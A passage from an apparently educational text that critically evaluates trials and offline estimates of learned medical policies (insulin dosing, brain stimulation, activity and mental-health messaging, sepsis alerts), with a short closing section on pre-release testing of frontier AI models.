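Before the trial, Wang and colleagues had the program and 15 doctors choose doses for 40 past patients, and compared these with an expert panel's recommendations. The program's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. For patients from another hospital, a panel preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. These comparisons can expose strange doses before anyone receives them. But they measure agreement with experts, so they can't show whether a dose the experts would reject would have been better for the patient.

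In the trial, 16 inpatients received the program's recommended doses for five days. Their mean blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 mmol/L in the last 24, and the share of time they spent in the target range rose from 61% to 86%. They spent about 1% of the time below the range in both periods, and none had severely low blood sugar.

The hospital had admitted these patients specifically to improve their blood sugar, so competent doctors would also have lowered it without the program. Because the trial had no control group, it can't show by how much. The absence of severe hypoglycemia among the 16 patients is also weak evidence of safety. If each patient had a 17% chance of it, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no cases in a group that size.

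The trial also didn't test the policy alone, because doctors approved each dose and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. If they refused recommendations at random, only a little over a third of ten-dose stretches would have followed the policy throughout. The recommendations they refused may well have included the most dangerous doses. That is a good reason to keep the doctors, but it means the results don't apply to the policy running without them.

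In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an app that adjusts pelvic-floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules after prostate surgery. They trained it with Q-learning on the diaries of 150 patients. In a pilot with 16 other patients, the median number of leaks fell from 7 a day to 4 over three months. They note that this kind of incontinence typically lasts 3 to 12 months, so some of these men would probably have improved anyway. They rightly call the findings exploratory. The app's reward mainly measured whether patients kept up with the programme rather than whether they stayed dry, so a policy could score well without helping them much.

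### Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

The most informative of the three studies had only four patients. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) worked with people who had electrodes implanted in the brain to relieve tremor and slowness of movement. Approved devices deliver pulses of a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can impair speech. Gao and colleagues wanted a policy that would lower the strength whenever the patient could manage with less.

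Every two seconds, their policy looked at the last 20 seconds of a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger when symptoms are worse. It then set the strength anywhere from zero to the level the clinicians had chosen. The reward was

−0.3 × strength − 1 if the rhythm was above a threshold

with strength as a fraction of the clinicians' level. Cutting the strength from 100% to 60% therefore saves 0.12 points per step. This is worth doing as long as it increases the time above the threshold by less than 12 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade for the patient is a medical judgment, and the number 0.3 settles it.

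The patients came to the clinic about once a month and tried two to four policies per visit, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes. Between these sessions they had one with standard stimulation, for comparison. Between visits, the researchers trained again on the old and new data combined. This is batch learning in rounds, much like the repeated version of the pass/fail test, but without the statistical test before each release.

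The learned policies used 20% to 55% less energy for stimulation, and the difference was statistically significant in all four patients. This was nearly inevitable, because the policy could lower the strength but never raise it above the standard level. To check whether symptoms got worse, Gao and colleagues measured the brain rhythm, the speed of opening and closing the hand, tremor and the patient's own rating. They found no significant difference from standard stimulation in most comparisons and concluded that the policies were "non-inferior".

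The data don't support calling the treatment "non-inferior". To show non-inferiority, researchers choose the largest loss of benefit they would accept and then show that the true loss is probably smaller. A non-significant difference may only mean that there were too few sessions, and each patient spent just 80 to 119 minutes in total on the full-sized policies. Sessions with the stimulation switched off differed significantly on most measures, so the tests could detect a large loss of benefit, but they could easily have missed a modest one.

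The trial is valuable here because Gao and colleagues also checked their offline estimates against results in the clinic. For each patient, they trained a model of the brain's response on past sessions, used it to predict the returns of six policies, and compared the predictions with the measured returns. The model generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling or a method that uses marginalised weights. The policy it ranked first also generally fell less far short of the best policy's return than those the other two methods ranked first. Six policies per patient is a small test, but the studies of sepsis records include no comparable check.

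The offline estimates also had an advantage over estimates from hospital records, because Gao and colleagues first collected data with strengths chosen at random above a safe minimum. The choice didn't depend on how unwell a patient looked, so these early data had no confounding, and they covered the whole permitted range. The hospital can't copy this directly with insulin, but it could randomise between two doses that its doctors consider equally reasonable.

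### Randomised trials of policies that learn during use

A text-message program can start with almost no knowledge and improve as people respond. The researchers accept poor early choices because a badly chosen message does little harm. Batch methods can bound a finished policy's value before deployment, but here the policy is still changing, so confidence comes from a trial of the whole learning procedure. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the researchers can compare average outcomes directly, without importance weights.

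Google ran PEARL, the larger of two recent trials, on users of its Fitbit activity trackers. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers enrolled 13,463 adults who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and randomly assigned them to four groups for 60 days. One group got no extra messages. The other three got one message a day, on one of six themes, in the morning or the afternoon. For the first of these three, the program chose the theme and time at random. For the second, it used a fixed rule based on a survey about what kept the person from exercising. For the third, a learning program chose, using each person's characteristics, recent steps and past messages. Its reward was the change in steps over the 24 hours after a message, relative to the person's usual level, and the researchers retrained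 it every week on data from the whole group.

The primary outcome was the change in daily steps between the month before the trial and its second month. Lee and colleagues specified four comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in daily steps | p-value, adjusted for four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random messages against none | +63 | 0.60 |
| Fixed rule against random messages | +12 | 0.88 |
| Learning program against random messages | +147 | 0.19 |
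| Learning program against fixed rule | +135 | 0.20 |

None of the four primary comparisons was statistically significant. In their abstract, Lee and colleagues present a gain of 210 steps over the group without messages (p = 0.01) as part of the primary analysis, but it isn't one of those four comparisons. They do write in their conclusion that the primary outcome was not significant. They registered the trial only afterwards, which makes it harder for outsiders to confirm what they had planned.

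The 95% interval for the learning program's advantage over random messages in the trial runs from about −15 to +309 steps, so the program could have had no effect or quite a worthwhile one. In the first month, its group took 218 to 296 more steps than each of the other three groups, and each difference was significant before any correction for multiple tests. Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect faded because the reward counted only the next 24 hours, so the program wasn't rewarded for choosing messages that would keep people interested for longer.

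Other features of the trial make the result hard to interpret. The analysis includes only 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled (the paper gives the share as 68%), because the rest were ineligible, withdrew or wore the tracker too little. The share analysed was 55% in the group without messages and 59% in the learning group, so the groups may no longer be quite comparable. And because the program learned from everyone in its group, one person's steps influenced which messages others received. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the margins of error in their day-by-day analysis too narrow. The same is probably true of the main comparisons.

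It is also unclear how much the program personalised its messages. Lee and colleagues write that it chose a message at random with probability ε, which they set at 0.7 or 0.8, but also that a lower ε means more random choices. If the first statement is right, at least 70% of the messages were random, so the trial compared random messages with mostly random ones and we would expect a small difference. If the second is right, at most 30% were random.

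*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports the second trial, which tested StayWell, a 60-day program of texts based on cognitive behavioural therapy. All participants got a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. One group got nothing else, a second also got tips chosen at random, and a third also got tips chosen by an algorithm to raise the person's next mood rating. The main analysis covers 1,121 adults. The researchers predicted that symptoms would fall most in the third group.

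| | Learning program | Random tips | Mood question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score | 3.14 | 2.50 | 2.66 |
| Fall in anxiety score | 2.94 | 2.10 | 2.18 |
| Mood questions answered | 74% | 76% | 81% |

The groups did not differ significantly in depression (p = 0.234) or anxiety (p = 0.053), so the trial did not support its main hypothesis. People who got no tips answered the daily question most often, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

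The program had little data to learn from. Each day it chose among six kinds of tip or no tip, and among three times of day, which makes 21 combinations. Over 60 days, that is fewer than three days per combination, and the program learned about each person only from that person's own replies. Participants in both the learning group and the random group received each kind of tip about eight times on average. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that pooling data across people might have worked better. PEARL pooled its data, but this made its participants' results depend on one another.

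They also report that the learning program helped people with mild depression. This result comes from one of four subgroup analyses they ran after seeing the main results, and the other three showed no effect. With four independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 is about 19%. A coding error sent the wrong messages to 97 people in the learning group, and the researchers removed those people from the analysis. Removing people from only one group after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

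In StayWell, the learning group's depression scores fell by 27% in two months, while people who only rated their mood improved by 24%. Without that control group, the researchers might have credited the program with the whole improvement. The trials of insulin dosing and incontinence exercises had no control group, so an equally large share of their before-and-after improvements could be unrelated to the policy.

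### Silent and supervised running

A program can go through two stages between testing on old records and a trial, and the plan for bringing the AI Clinician to the bedside included both. In the first, the program reads live data from current patients and produces recommendations that the treating doctors don't see. In the second, the doctors see each recommendation and decide whether to follow it.

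Silent running is good at finding faults in the connection between the program and the ward. Suppose a laboratory takes 40 minutes to analyse a blood sample, but the old records list the result under the time when the nurse took the sample. A program trained on those records would learn to use results 40 minutes before any doctor had them. Tests on held-out records would not reveal this, because they contain the same times. On the ward the result is not yet available, so the recommendations change, and an analyst can see why by comparing the live inputs with the stored ones. Silent running can also expose wrong units, broken data feeds and patients unlike any in the training data.

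It can also find rare bad recommendations without hurting anyone, provided it runs on enough patients. Someone still has to recognise each one as dangerous, which is easy for a tenfold overdose but difficult for a dose that is slightly too high for a particular patient.

But silent running can't show whether patients would do better under the policy, because doctors still choose their treatment. The hospital gains newer records, perhaps with more accurate times, but evaluating the policy from them requires the same importance weights or models as before, with the same risk of confounding.

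Supervised running does change some treatments. It can show how often doctors accept the advice, which recommendations they refuse and why, and whether the program slows them down. Wang and colleagues ran a stage like this with 20 patients before their trial. Doctors adopted a larger share of the program's plans at a second review at least two weeks later, when it reached 77.5%. The researchers interpret this as growing trust. Trust can grow because the advice is good or because checking every dose is tiring, and the adoption rate doesn't show which.

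Supervised running also does not show by itself that the advice helps. Doctors may follow it more often for straightforward patients, who would have done well anyway. The same bias makes patients whose care matched a policy look healthier in old records. To measure the benefit, the hospital has to decide at random which patients' doctors see the recommendations. This would be a modest extension of the second stage and would make it a proper trial.

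### A sepsis alert that spread before independent tests

Hospitals don't always go through these steps. The best-known example is a sepsis alert from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. The alert predicts which patients have or will develop sepsis but does not choose a treatment. It is much easier to test than a policy because a hospital can run it on old records and compare each prediction with what happened to the patient, without having to guess what would have happened under another treatment. Even so, hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before independent researchers published a large test.

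Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

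These results are from one hospital, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of when sepsis begins. But a hospital that bought the model based on the developer's figures had evidence only that it had worked elsewhere, by the developer's measure.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how the score changed with the timing of the predictions, again with data from Michigan. It was about 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to guessing for those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and drugs they had ordered. An alert that mostly repeats the doctors' suspicion can look accurate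 in the records but add little to what they know. This problem is closely related to the error of pairing a treatment with its own result.

In 2022 Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model that used a different definition of sepsis onset and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms. But local training gives each hospital a somewhat different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence for the next, and each has to run its own test.

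TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, also predicts sepsis and leaves treatment to doctors, but it has better evidence from actual use. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed its use in five hospitals, where it monitored about 590,000 patients (*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*). Their main analysis covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. After adjustment for recorded differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

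This difference is large, but the study wasn't randomized. It compares prompt responses to the alert with slow or missing ones, not hospitals that have the alert with hospitals that don't. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly when the signs are clear and the ward is quiet, and those patients may do better for other reasons. Some patients would have received prompt treatment even without the alert. The study is good evidence that clinicians use the system and that patients they treat quickly do better, but it doesn't establish how many deaths the alert itself prevents.

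### Offline estimates checked by live tests

Internet companies can check their offline estimates far more easily because they constantly run live comparisons. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) checked such estimates at Criteo, a company that chooses which products to show in online advertisements. They used its logs to estimate how much a new version of the system would change business results, and compared the estimates with live tests that randomly assigned users to the old or new version.

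The standard importance-sampling estimators did poorly. Limiting very large weights, much as the truncated bound limits weighted returns, discards part of the value of choices that the old system rarely made. If the new system makes those choices often, the estimate can be far too low. Gilotte and colleagues built two estimators that predict the missing part, and these agreed better with the live results.

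Criteo could learn which estimators to trust by comparing their estimates with live results. A hospital that has never run a randomised trial of a dosing rule has no such results, so it has to choose an estimator by reasoning about the methods or by looking at how they performed in simulations and in other businesses. Advertising is also a favourable case because a poor week loses only money, and because a computer makes every choice and can log its probability.

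### Releasing a frontier AI model

Developers of large AI models face a similar decision about release, with much less theory to guide them. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help novices create known biological or chemical threats, only once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Withholding a model under this rule resembles the answer "no solution found", but the tests behind the decision don't come with an error rate δ. To calculate one, testers would need a random sample of the tasks users will give the model, and nobody knows the distribution of those tasks in advance. Testers instead choose tasks to provoke failures, and users later bring tasks that no tester thought of. Developers also retrain a model after it fails, so unless they write new tests each time, they use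 the same data to choose the model and to judge it. A failed test can still justify withholding a model, but a passed test supports release only as far as it resembles the tasks the model will be given in use.
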